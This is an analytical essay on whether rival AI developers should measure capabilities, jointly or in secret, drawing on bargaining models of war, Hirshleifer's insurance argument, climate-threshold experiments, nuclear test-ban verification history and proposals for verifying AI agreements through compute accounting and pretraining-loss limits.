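At an offer of 0.417, looking is worth only 0.007 to A. If looking costs between 0.007 and 0.0625, A looks only some of the time in equilibrium. If B expected A to stay ignorant, it would offer 0.25, and A would look. If B expected A to look, it would offer 0.417, and looking would not be worth the cost. B instead offers 0.5 minus the square root of the cost of looking, which leaves A indifferent between looking and not looking. A looks just often enough to make this B's best offer.

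| Cost to A of learning its strength | B's offer | Chance that A learns | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.007 | 0.417 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.0225 | 0.35 | 83% | 25% |
| Just below 0.0625 | About 0.25 | 67% | 33% |
| Above 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |

War is most likely when the cost of learning is barely low enough for A to look. As that cost rises towards 0.0625, A looks less often, but B also offers less, and the lower offer has the larger effect on the risk of war.

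Cheaper testing could therefore be dangerous. If tests start out too expensive to be worthwhile, a small fall in their cost raises the chance of war from zero to a third. As long as the tests stay secret, further falls reduce that chance only to 17%. A would still welcome cheaper tests, because its average payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.42 as the cost falls to zero, while B is left worse off.

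Gibilisco and colleagues also give an example in which fighting does much less damage and A's strength is much more uncertain. The chance of war is about 74% when the cost of testing A's strength is very low, and it jumps to about 80% when the cost is slightly higher. It then falls to about 39%, and drops to zero once the cost exceeds 0.109. The jump occurs because B now makes a low offer when it believes A has tested itself. A weak A that has tested itself accepts, but an untested A refuses and fights. If B makes that low offer, A's testing makes war less likely. Even so, peace is certain only when the cost is too high for A to test itself.

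These results are a case against secret tests more than against measurement, because the two sides could settle, as in the earlier example, if B also saw the result. That is one reason to consider joint measurement. If A prefers to hide its result, it might at least prove that it has run a test. In the first illustration, A would want to do so because B offers more when it knows A is informed.

The order of moves also matters. Gibilisco and colleagues point out that if B had to make its offer before A decided whether to look, B could sometimes offer enough that A would accept without looking. With a learning cost of 0.0225, an offer of 0.35 would be enough. They think this order fits a scheduled summit better than a fast-moving crisis.

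### Information that destroys insurance

Rivals can lose from a test even when it is run openly. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considers people who own claims to corn that pay out only in certain weather. Suppose one farmer will harvest 100 sacks in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a neighbour will harvest the reverse. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the farmers can swap half of their claims, and each is then sure of 50 sacks.

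If a perfect forecast arrives before they trade, one of them is left with a worthless claim and nothing to exchange. Before the forecast, each therefore faces an even chance of ending up with 100 sacks or none. Hirshleifer concludes that a community of risk-averse people would pay a forecaster to keep quiet until they had traded. Economists call this loss of insurance the Hirshleifer effect.

If only one person hears the forecast, however, that person can profit from it. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone will have 200 units of corn in one state of the world and 80 in the other. Someone who secretly learns that the first state is coming can sell claims to corn in the second state to people who don't know the claims are worthless, and end up with about 333 units. The forecast adds no corn, so the gain comes entirely from other people. Like the teams in the race, each person wants to see the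 forecast even though the group would be better off if nobody did.

Rivals who divide the good before they know who is stronger, as in the earlier example with chances of 0.7 and 0.3, get the same kind of insurance. A test before they sign would remove it, even if both sides watch the test and trust the result. In Hirshleifer's market, a forecast made after people have traded does no such harm, because the trades stand. The rivals' deal, however, might not hold after a later test.

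### Treaties and the veil of uncertainty

Political scientists have made a similar argument about treaties. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) uses the phrase "veil of uncertainty" for conditions that make it hard for parties to predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) credits Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan with coining the term. Young distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people do not know their role in society.

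According to Kolstad and Ulph, Young holds that uncertainty makes agreement easier because parties harden their positions once they know who will win and lose. Kolstad and Ulph contrast this with the economist Richard Cooper's view that countries agree to solve a common problem only after settling most of the uncertainty about it.

A climate-treaty model by the economists Na and Shin supports Young. Finus and Pintassilgo restate it in a form that is easy to work through. Three countries decide whether to join a treaty and then how much pollution to cut. A country that cuts y units bears a cost of y²/2. Each country benefits from the total cut, with one gaining 1 per unit, another 2 and the third 3. Treaty members choose the cuts that maximise their joint payoff, while a country outside the treaty maximises its own.

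Before the countries know their own rates, each expects a rate of 2. If all three join, each cuts 6 units and expects a payoff of 2 × 18 − 18, or 18. A country that stayed out would cut 2 units while the other two cut 4 each, and its expected payoff would be 2 × 10 − 2, which is also 18. Finus and Pintassilgo assume that an indifferent country joins, so all three do.

If the countries learn their rates first, the one with a rate of 1 would get 18 − 18, or nothing, from a treaty of all three. It would get 10.5 outside the treaty, so it leaves. The other two cannot sustain a treaty either, because the country with a rate of 2 gets 9.5 inside and 10 outside. With no treaty, the countries' combined payoff is 29, compared with 54 when they decide without knowing their rates. If the rates were closer together, two of the countries would still cooperate, but never all three.

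This support is weaker than it first appears. The full treaty holds behind the veil only because indifferent countries join. It also requires that there are only three countries, since Kolstad and Ulph note that in models of this type no more than three ever join, however many there are. In their own model, countries learn how bad climate damage will be for all of them, not which will suffer most. Learning then increases the average number of members but still tends to reduce total welfare.

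Side payments can even reverse Na and Shin's result. Once the three countries know their rates, each will stay in the treaty only if it gets at least what it would get by leaving. Those amounts are 10.5, 18 and 22.5, or 51 in total, and the treaty produces 54, so the country with the highest rate can pay the one with the lowest to stay and still do better than it would by leaving. Before they know their rates, the countries need all 54 to stay in. Finus and Pintassilgo likewise find that a suitable system of transfers can turn learning from an obstacle into an advantage. For technology races, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest identifying states that are far behind and offering them shared technology or payments so that they do not race.

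### Objections

Capability in the race model means a team's ability to do the research, which Emery-Xu and colleagues think of as the product of things like national income and military spending. AI tests measure what a finished model can do. A good result is some evidence that the developer is good at research, but the developer may have spent more than its rivals or been lucky. The finding that ignorance is safer therefore does not apply directly to testing finished models.

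Some tests of finished models measure something closer to s, the chance that using the system will not end in disaster. In the race model, each team already knows this number exactly, and the winner never checks its system before using it. A test that found dangerous faults in time could offset much of the risk from taking less care over safety. With two teams that privately know their capabilities, the risk of disaster is 49%. If testing prevented 60% of the disasters, the risk would fall to 20%, the same as when the teams don't know their capabilities, provided they did not respond to testing by taking less care.

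Developers also need to know about a dangerous ability before they can guard against it. Hirshleifer's result that public information has no social value holds only where people trade a fixed stock of goods. If they can also invest, a public forecast lets them choose the investment that will pay off, and this gain may outweigh the loss of insurance. In the model in *The Two Faces of Information*, public information makes it harder for people to share risks but easier to protect themselves, and the paper sets out the conditions under which sharing risks protects them better.

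Whether measuring AI capabilities does more good than harm probably depends on what the test reveals. If a test shows that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, every developer with a similar model can add safeguards, and they can all benefit. A test that only ranks two rivals reveals little they could guard against and may lead them to speed up development. These two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, because a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is both a hazard and a competitive advantage.

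Finally, ignorance may not last. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower bound and expect real states to know something about how to build a new technology. Developers today know much more than that, because they have to test their models to improve and sell them, and they can try the models their rivals release.

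If developers will test anyway, rivals who decline to measure capabilities together will soon have their own results and have to guess at each other's. In the race model this is private knowledge, which is at least as dangerous as ignorance. In the bargaining model it resembles the case where secret tests are very cheap. In the first illustration, that case has a 17% chance of war, whereas a test that both sides could see would have led to a settlement. The argument for not measuring is stronger for abilities that no developer yet has a reason to test, and for future AI models.

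## The view that shared uncertainty leads to conflict

Other writers think ignorance is dangerous even when nobody hides anything. Rivals who lack the same fact may make different guesses about it. For example, they may know the odds of a breakthrough but not its date, or know that AI becomes dangerous at some level of capability but not which level.

### Different readings of the same evidence

Suppose A and B have read the same reports and have no secrets, but each puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. If each loses 0.1 by fighting, both expect 0.6 from a fight, and no division of a good worth 1 satisfies both. By Fearon's condition, they could settle only if their combined loss from fighting were at least 0.4.

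In a passage that Slantchev and Tarar quote, Geoffrey Blainey attributes most wars to crises in which the sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power". On this account, the estimates can conflict even if nobody has a secret, so the explanation also applies when the sides share the same uncertainty.

Fey and Ramsay's theorem about mutual optimism assumes that each side learns from the other's willingness to fight, but rivals with different priors may not learn from it. Slantchev and Tarar describe how a state may believe that its opponent is incapable of seeing the truth. Nothing the opponent does will then change that state's mind, and the state may even want to fight to teach the opponent a lesson.

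Two AI developers could easily look at the same published results and each conclude that it will win. This could happen if one has more computers and believes that computing power will limit progress, while the other has better researchers and believes that better algorithms will get round the limit.

### Fighting as a source of evidence

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, model two nations that start with different priors about which would win a war fought to the end. The war is a random walk, in which each battle moves the nations closer to victory for one side or the other. They can bargain as they fight, and both can see the battles and treat them as evidence.

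A small example shows how this could lead them to settle. A starts with the beliefs of someone who has seen A win seven of ten clashes, and B with those of someone who has seen A win three of ten. Suppose they then fight n real clashes and A wins w of them. A now puts its chance of winning the next one at (7 + w)/(10 + n), and B puts A's chance at (3 + w)/(10 + n). The difference is 4/(10 + n), regardless of who won the clashes. It starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.2 after ten clashes. If the next clash would decide who gets the good, and the two sides' combined losses from fighting it would equal 0.2 of the good's value, they can now settle.

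This fits Smith and Stam's model, in which a later dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. The longer and costlier the previous war was, the sooner any renewed fighting is likely to end.

Branislav Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* presents a related model in which states learn more from making and rejecting offers than from battles. One side in the model has information that the other lacks, so a refusal can reveal some of it. Rivals with no private information have less to learn from each other's refusals, so they depend more on trials of strength.

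Rivals could test which of them is stronger without going to war. Suppose the winner of a war would take the whole of a good, but each side would lose 0.1 of its value by fighting. If each side thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from war. Now suppose a test could show for certain which side would win, and the rivals agree beforehand to give the predicted winner 0.95 of the good and the other side 0.05. Each expects 0.68 from this deal. Neither has reason to break it once the result is known, because the predicted winner would get only 0.9 by fighting, and the other side would lose 0.1 and gain nothing. Rivals with differing priors therefore have a strong reason to want a joint measurement, provided they can agree on what would count as a decisive test.

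### Can rational rivals disagree?

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object to this use of differing priors. They argue that rivals with a common prior can disagree in all the ways that Smith and Stam want to explain, and that evidence can even increase their disagreement.

One of Fey and Ramsay's examples has six equally likely possibilities, and A would win a war in only the first two. A knows that either the second or the sixth is true, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B knows that the second, the fifth or the sixth is true, so it puts A's chance at 1/3. Both sides then learn that the sixth is false. A is now sure of winning, while B thinks A's chance is 1/2, so the gap between their estimates has grown from 1/6 to 1/2. If war would bring joint losses of 0.2, the two sides could have settled before this news but not after it, unless each also learned something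 from the other's demands. Fey and Ramsay add that if the two countries learn enough, their estimates must eventually converge.

They also ask where a difference in priors could come from. If it comes from education, culture or experience, it is a difference in information, and Robert Aumann argued in 1998 that rational people who differ only in their information should have a common prior. If it has no source, they think that saying nations fight because their priors differ explains very little, much like saying that they fight because they enjoy it.

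Smith and Stam (2006) reply in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* that assuming different priors is useful for studying how rational parties might settle their disagreement during a war. This defense does not explain where the different priors come from.

The dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because exchanging test scores might not remove a difference in judgement, whether one calls it a difference in priors or in private information. In Fey and Ramsay's example, the disagreement comes from private information, and the sides could end it by pooling what they know. But an AI researcher's judgement about which methods will work may rest on years of experiments, many of them unrecorded failures, so a rival's inspector could copy every test score and still not acquire that judgement.

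### A breakthrough with no known date

Rivals can also fight when they agree about everything, including the odds. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) study two states that divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. Either state may acquire a new weapon by chance, and both know how likely this is and how much it would change the balance of power. The only thing they don't know is when it will happen, and neither knows more about that than the other.

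Suppose A already has the weapon and B may get it. A would win a war with probability p10 now and with the lower probability p11 once B has the weapon too. In each period B has a probability λ of getting it. War settles the division for good, and it costs the sides cA and cB in every later period. To prevent an attack, B can offer A the whole benefit for as long as B lacks the weapon, but it can't commit itself beyond that. A attacks if

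p10 − cA + (δ/(1 − δ))λ(p10 − p11) > 1 + (δ/(1 − δ))λ(cA + cB),

where δ is, as before, the weight on the next period.

Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now and a 0.5 chance once both states have the weapon. Each side loses 0.1 a year from a war, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. War now is then worth 8 to A in total discounted value. If B has a 5% chance of getting the weapon each year, peace can be worth up to about 8.8 to A, so the states can settle. If the chance is 20%, peace is worth at most about 7.4, so A attacks. The states can settle only if the yearly chance is no higher than about 11%.

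This is Fearon's commitment problem, except that the date of the shift in power is uncertain. A acts on what it expects, so it may attack to prevent a shift that is decades away, or hold back just before one happens. A report on the present strength of both sides would not help, because both already know it.

Bas and Coe illustrate this with the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began selling muskets to Māori tribes on the northern coast. Nobody knew where the next ship would land. Tribes with muskets attacked tribes without them, and by some estimates the fighting killed or displaced more than a quarter of the Māori population. Bas and Coe interpret the attacks as an attempt to exploit an advantage that would soon disappear.

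War can also break out before either side has the weapon, if one side is much more likely than the other to benefit. The risk then depends on the average change that the states expect in the balance of power, across every combination of who might get the weapon first. If A expects this change to go heavily against it, A may attack at once, and it has more reason to do so if it expects a war later anyway.

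In the nuclear cases that Bas and Coe discuss, states knew that a rival was trying to build a bomb. The United States knew this about the Soviet Union, for example, but not how close it was to succeeding. AI rivals are in a similar position, since everyone knows that the leading companies are trying to build more capable models. *Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, examines a different situation, in which a state chooses whether to build up its power and its rival may not see the choice. If the rival can see it, the threat of attack deters the build-up and peace holds. If the rival can't, it may attack on suspicion, sometimes when there is no build-up. In this model, the state knows whether it is arming, so inspections of its conduct could give its rival the missing information.

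### Watching and waiting

A programme's chance of success usually grows as it advances, and Bas and Coe show that the case for attacking grows with it, so a state with a monopoly may prefer to wait and put off the cost of war. In the late 1940s, US intelligence expected the first Soviet nuclear test by 1953 and considered 1951 or 1952 unlikely. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Bas and Coe suggest that American leaders did not attack partly because they believed they had years left, but accept that the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that war looked too costly.

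Better information would not necessarily have kept the peace. If the United States had been able to follow the Soviet programme exactly, it would have known when success was imminent, which is when an attack is most tempting. A state that cannot see its rival's progress has to spread its estimate of when the rival will succeed over many years, and may never feel an urgent need to act. Inspections can reassure a rival if progress is slow, but they raise the risk of attack if progress is fast.

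With the numbers above, A never attacks if B has a constant 10% chance of getting the weapon each year. But if both sides knew that the weapon would arrive in exactly ten years, A would accept B's concessions until just before it arrived, and then attack.

Partial information can also be dangerous. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that observes a rival's nuclear programme imperfectly. In their model, the rival can acquire nuclear weapons unexpectedly, suspected progress can cause crises, and the state might launch a war by mistake. In related work on deals to stop such programmes, Bas and Coe find that agreement is most likely when a programme is rudimentary or believed to be close to success. The later deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects to be offered one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme.

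### An unknown danger point

Besides fearing each other, the rivals may face a common danger that they can avoid only if all of them hold back, such as a level of AI capability beyond which nobody could control the systems. Economists have studied this problem in the case of climate change, where warming past some unknown point may cause a catastrophe.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this view on 500 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy and contribute up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. The students first announced a target for the group and a personal pledge, neither of them binding, and then chose their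 contributions.

The threshold always averaged 150 chips. One set of groups knew that it was exactly 150, while the others knew only its range, within which every value was equally likely.

The theory predicts that cooperation drops sharply once the range of possible thresholds exceeds a certain width. A student who has used up the cheap chips pays €1 for another and gets €0.05 back, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of R chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/R, which is worth €15/R to the buyer. The chip is therefore worth buying only if R is less than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. When the range is wider, each student does better by leaving the expense to others, even though the group would still gain from paying.

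| Range of the threshold | Groups that were sure to avoid the disaster | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the 145–155 condition that were not certain to avoid the disaster had at least a 30% chance of doing so. In the three wider conditions, the disaster was certain for every group but one, which reduced its risk by 7%. The students gave up a good deal of money. In the 140–160 condition, each member would have ended up with €32 if the group had contributed 160 chips in equal shares, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed.

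Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. A loss that is equally likely to be €10 or €20 averages €15, so the calculation is the same as for a certain loss of €15 for anyone who cares only about averages. Barrett and Dannenberg found in an earlier experiment that such uncertainty did not change how people behaved.

These results suggest that a measurement is useful only if it is precise. Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty but did not save any group. Even METR's estimates of the time horizons of existing models can have wide margins of error, and nobody has established at what time horizon models become dangerous.

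In practice, a warning would also arrive late, after the parties had got used to acting without one. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Australia played a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player had $40 to keep or contribute. In three of the four conditions, the players knew at first only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. The narrower warning increased cooperation and lowered the chance of disaster, though not reliably. The wider one did not achieve this.

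### Deterrence between AI rivals

In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Eric Drexler argues that states may interpret the same uncertainty about AI very differently, so that one side's reasonable precaution looks like aggression to the other. Soldiers, scientists and politicians within one government may also disagree in this way, and he doubts that diplomacy can remove the risk of miscalculation. He presents this as a plausible danger and does not try to measure it.

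Drexler's main conclusion is nevertheless that uncertainty favours cooperation. No state can be confident of winning an AI race, so each has reason to look for a safer course. He sees more danger when the uncertainty ends, because a state that became convinced it was losing might resort to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear weapons. Bas and Coe find a similar danger in a breakthrough that both sides can see coming.

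In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They propose to rely on this threat to deter such attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

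The threat works only if states can tell when to carry it out. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but progress towards superintelligence may look like ordinary work in a data centre. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis warns that a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves might be over before rivals noticed and responded. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly doubt, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), that states would see each other's progress clearly enough.

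Spying or inspections could solve this problem only if the developer itself knew how close it was. Otherwise an early attack might destroy a project that posed no threat, and a late one might fail. The state facing attack also could not be sure how far it could go without provoking one.

### Is ignorance to blame?

Those who think shared uncertainty is harmless can answer much of this. The rivals who each claim a 0.7 chance of winning fail to agree because their estimates conflict. If both put A's chance at 0.5, they would be just as ignorant as before, but they could settle.

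In Bas and Coe's model, a shift in power causes war, and uncertainty about when the shift will come often delays or prevents the war. They also consider states that do not know what the next weapon will be. Most new weapons change the balance of power only a little, so these states expect a small change and neither has much reason to attack. Bas and Coe conclude that war before either side has a new weapon is more likely when both know what it will be. The same reasoning applies to two AI developers with equal prospects, since neither expects to fall behind on average. It is less reassuring if both already expect the next breakthrough to be decisive and think one of them is more likely to make it.

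The answer is weakest for the threshold experiments. The students had the same information and no reason to disagree about the odds, yet the wider range alone was enough to undo their cooperation. This happened because nobody could hold them to their pledges. Fear of crossing a known threshold is enough to keep people to their promises. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when the threshold is unknown, the parties need some other penalty for breaking them, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. To apply such penalties, AI rivals would need to verify each other's conduct, such as how much computing power each was using, and they could do that without knowing where the danger point lies.

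## The view that verification can produce the missing facts

Verification can help rivals even when they do not know how capable their models are. Inspectors cannot record an ability that nobody has measured, but the rivals can measure it together. They can also count the chips and training runs that go into a model, check that neither side has run tests in secret, and agree in advance on how each will respond to particular results in later tests.

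### Measuring together

In a joint measurement, the rivals first agree on the tasks, how to score them, and how much work the testers will put into elicitation. Their own staff then run the tests side by side, or a third party runs them on both models. Both sides learn a figure that neither had. Government AI institutes have already run joint tests.

Both sides should get the result at the same time. In the earlier example where A's system is either strong or weak, war occurs half the time if only A knows which. If one developer received the scores a week before its rival, both would be in that situation for a week.

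Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a trusted execution environment could help. This is a sealed area of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. It could also confirm that the model under test is the one the developer uses. The approved code could send the scores to both sides at once. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced state. They add that the science of testing models is young, so many important properties may remain impossible to test even if the security is perfect.

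A rough test may disturb an existing deal less than a perfect one. In the same example, where A's chance of winning is either 0.7 or 0.3 and each side's losses are 0.1, a perfect test would upset an even split. Suppose instead that the test is right only three times in four. If it indicates a strong system, both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.6, so A's share has to lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If it indicates a weak one, A's chance is 0.4 and its share has to lie between 0.3 and 0.5. An even split just holds in both cases. Rivals who need a test for another purpose, such as choosing safeguards, could therefore use one this accurate without reopening their deal, as long as neither has a better test of its own.

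The joint score is still only a lower bound on what each model can do, and it does not measure how useful an ability would be in a conflict.

### Precedents from nuclear testing

Cold War rivals practised joint measurement for years before they agreed to ban nuclear tests. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both blocs and neutral countries, to work out how states could pool seismic records to detect underground explosions. The group held large international trials starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. In the first, countries mainly exchanged measurements taken from their records, and in the second they exchanged the recordings as well. The network the group designed became the basis for seismic monitoring under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

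The United States and the Soviet Union found it harder to agree on verification when they already had a treaty. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the long dispute over how to check compliance.

American analysts estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests from the strength of their seismic waves, using a formula based on explosions of known size, many of them in Nevada. But hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, so a bomb of the same size produces a stronger signal at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons. In 1977 the US Air Force's scientific reviewers accepted that the formula needed a correction for Soviet sites. To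 avoid underestimating Soviet tests, they chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on tests. With the best estimate of the correction, the Soviet results were consistent with tests within that limit.

The Reagan administration wanted to rely instead on a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they estimate the explosion's size from how fast the cable shortens. In 1988 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would be no great improvement on well-calibrated seismic measurements.

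That year the two countries held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The American ambassador to the talks said the explosion was clearly below the limit. The readings were compatible, since CORRTEX had a stated error of about 30% and 163 is 16% more than 140.

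The second explosion took place in Kazakhstan on 14 September. In a statement that day, the United States said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX, "our preferred method", was effective (Reagan Library, 1988). Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated the Soviet test at 118 kilotons, using four seismic stations within 750 kilometres.

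The two governments completed new verification rules that included on-site measurement, and the US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. Van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, argue that measurement had never been the main obstacle. In their account, officials who opposed a ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay it, and promoted CORRTEX knowing that it could not detect secret tests, because someone has to install its cable beforehand. If they are right, better measurement alone would not have produced an agreement.

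The experiment is also an imperfect precedent for shared uncertainty. A country could measure the size of its own explosion from the radioactive products, so much of what its rival lacked was information the country already had. Their shared problem was the lack of a method that both trusted.

AI rivals could avoid some of this trouble by choosing their method before either knows which side it will favour. They could also calibrate it, perhaps by running their tests on the same openly available model and comparing scores before testing their own models. The 1974 treaty provided for similar calibration by requiring each country to supply data on two explosions from each distinct testing area, so that the other could correct its formula, but the exchange did not happen until June 1988.

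### Counting what goes into a model

Inspectors can count chips and training operations even if nobody can predict the resulting abilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how states might do this for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

They divide the work between declared and undeclared computing. Where a developer has declared its computing, inspectors check that it produced its models and their outputs in the way it describes, and that the models have any properties the agreement requires. Inspectors must also look for undeclared computing, in both known and hidden data centres.

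Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the data that passes between chips, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of any one layer could be enough on its own, so an agreement could survive even if a rival defeats one of them. The three layers that depend on hardware need much more research. The others could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

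One of the main techniques is compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done. Inspectors check the register by repeating a sample of the work in a facility that both sides trust. They then add up the remaining chip-hours to see whether there are enough for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard against a determined state, because the two sides would struggle to build such a facility and a developer could spread a training run over many small sites. One of their remedies is to limit how much data can leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The groups could still send text to users but could not exchange the much larger volumes of data that a big training run needs.

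Other proposals concern how a company divides its computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log the purpose of each job and publish the totals. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts the share of computing used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. They think companies under pressure could defeat the basic version of this scheme, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing and announces a plan to embed outside evaluators in the company.

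Another option is to limit pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a basis for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards.

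Only some of these rules require a finding about what a model can do.

| Proposed rule | What inspectors must establish | Does it need a capability finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay where their owner declared them | The number and location of chips | No |
| No training run exceeds a set number of operations | How many operations each run used | No |
| Capability research gets no more than a set share of computing | The purpose of each job | No |
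| No model goes below a set pretraining loss | How well the model predicts an agreed text | No, but they must test the model |
| Developers run certain weapons-related tests before wide release | That the tests took place properly | No |
| Wide release waits if those tests show unmanageable risk | How much the model would help someone acquire a weapon | Yes |

Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can confirm that a model used fewer than a given number of operations without knowing whether the limit makes anyone safer. Recent evidence suggests that such a limit could miss a great deal. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer.

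Loss tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, because it also reflects better data and methods. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on text from its own code, expressed as the logarithm of perplexity. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that this figure fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Rivals who shared such figures would notice an acceleration even if they couldn't predict what it would lead to. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

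The main weakness of loss is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki by publishing his company's losses. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of the reply, developers held to a limit on pretraining would have more reason to push reinforcement learning further, and could use the delay to find better ways of training.

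Two companies' figures may not be comparable either. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do. This lowers the average loss per piece and makes Anthropic look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would remove that distortion. The companies would also need to agree on a text that neither had used in training.

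Counting inputs gives both sides some assurance that neither is investing far more than the other. If their methods are also equally good, Bas and Coe's reasoning about rivals with equal prospects implies that neither has much reason to attack. But inspectors who only count chips will not notice if one side has discovered a better method.

### Checking that nobody has looked

Rivals who decide not to measure an ability need some assurance that the other side has not secretly measured it. In the earlier example, if B put the probability of a secret test above 2/3, B made the low offer and an untested A went to war. Inspectors only have to bring B's estimate below 2/3 to prevent this, which doesn't require proving that no test took place.

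Suppose B starts out 80% sure that A has run a secret test, and an inspection would discover such a test half the time. If the inspectors find nothing, B's estimate falls to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 2/3.

An inspection with slightly better than even odds of discovering the test is therefore enough for B to make the offer that keeps the peace. The prospect of discovery also deters A from testing, since a penalty adds to the cost of secret learning. In Gibilisco and colleagues' model, A does not try to learn in secret if that cost is high enough.

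Even this modest standard may be hard to meet with compute accounting. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for them with an error of 6%, up to 4.3 million chip-hours could go unexplained. A test that used 1,000 chips for a week would take 168,000 chip-hours, or about 0.2% of the month's total. Inspectors might therefore miss dozens of secret tests, even if they could easily rule out a large secret training run.

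Staff would be a better source, because someone has to design the test and read the results. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. But a company that leaves its testing to AI agents can ensure that very few people know the results.

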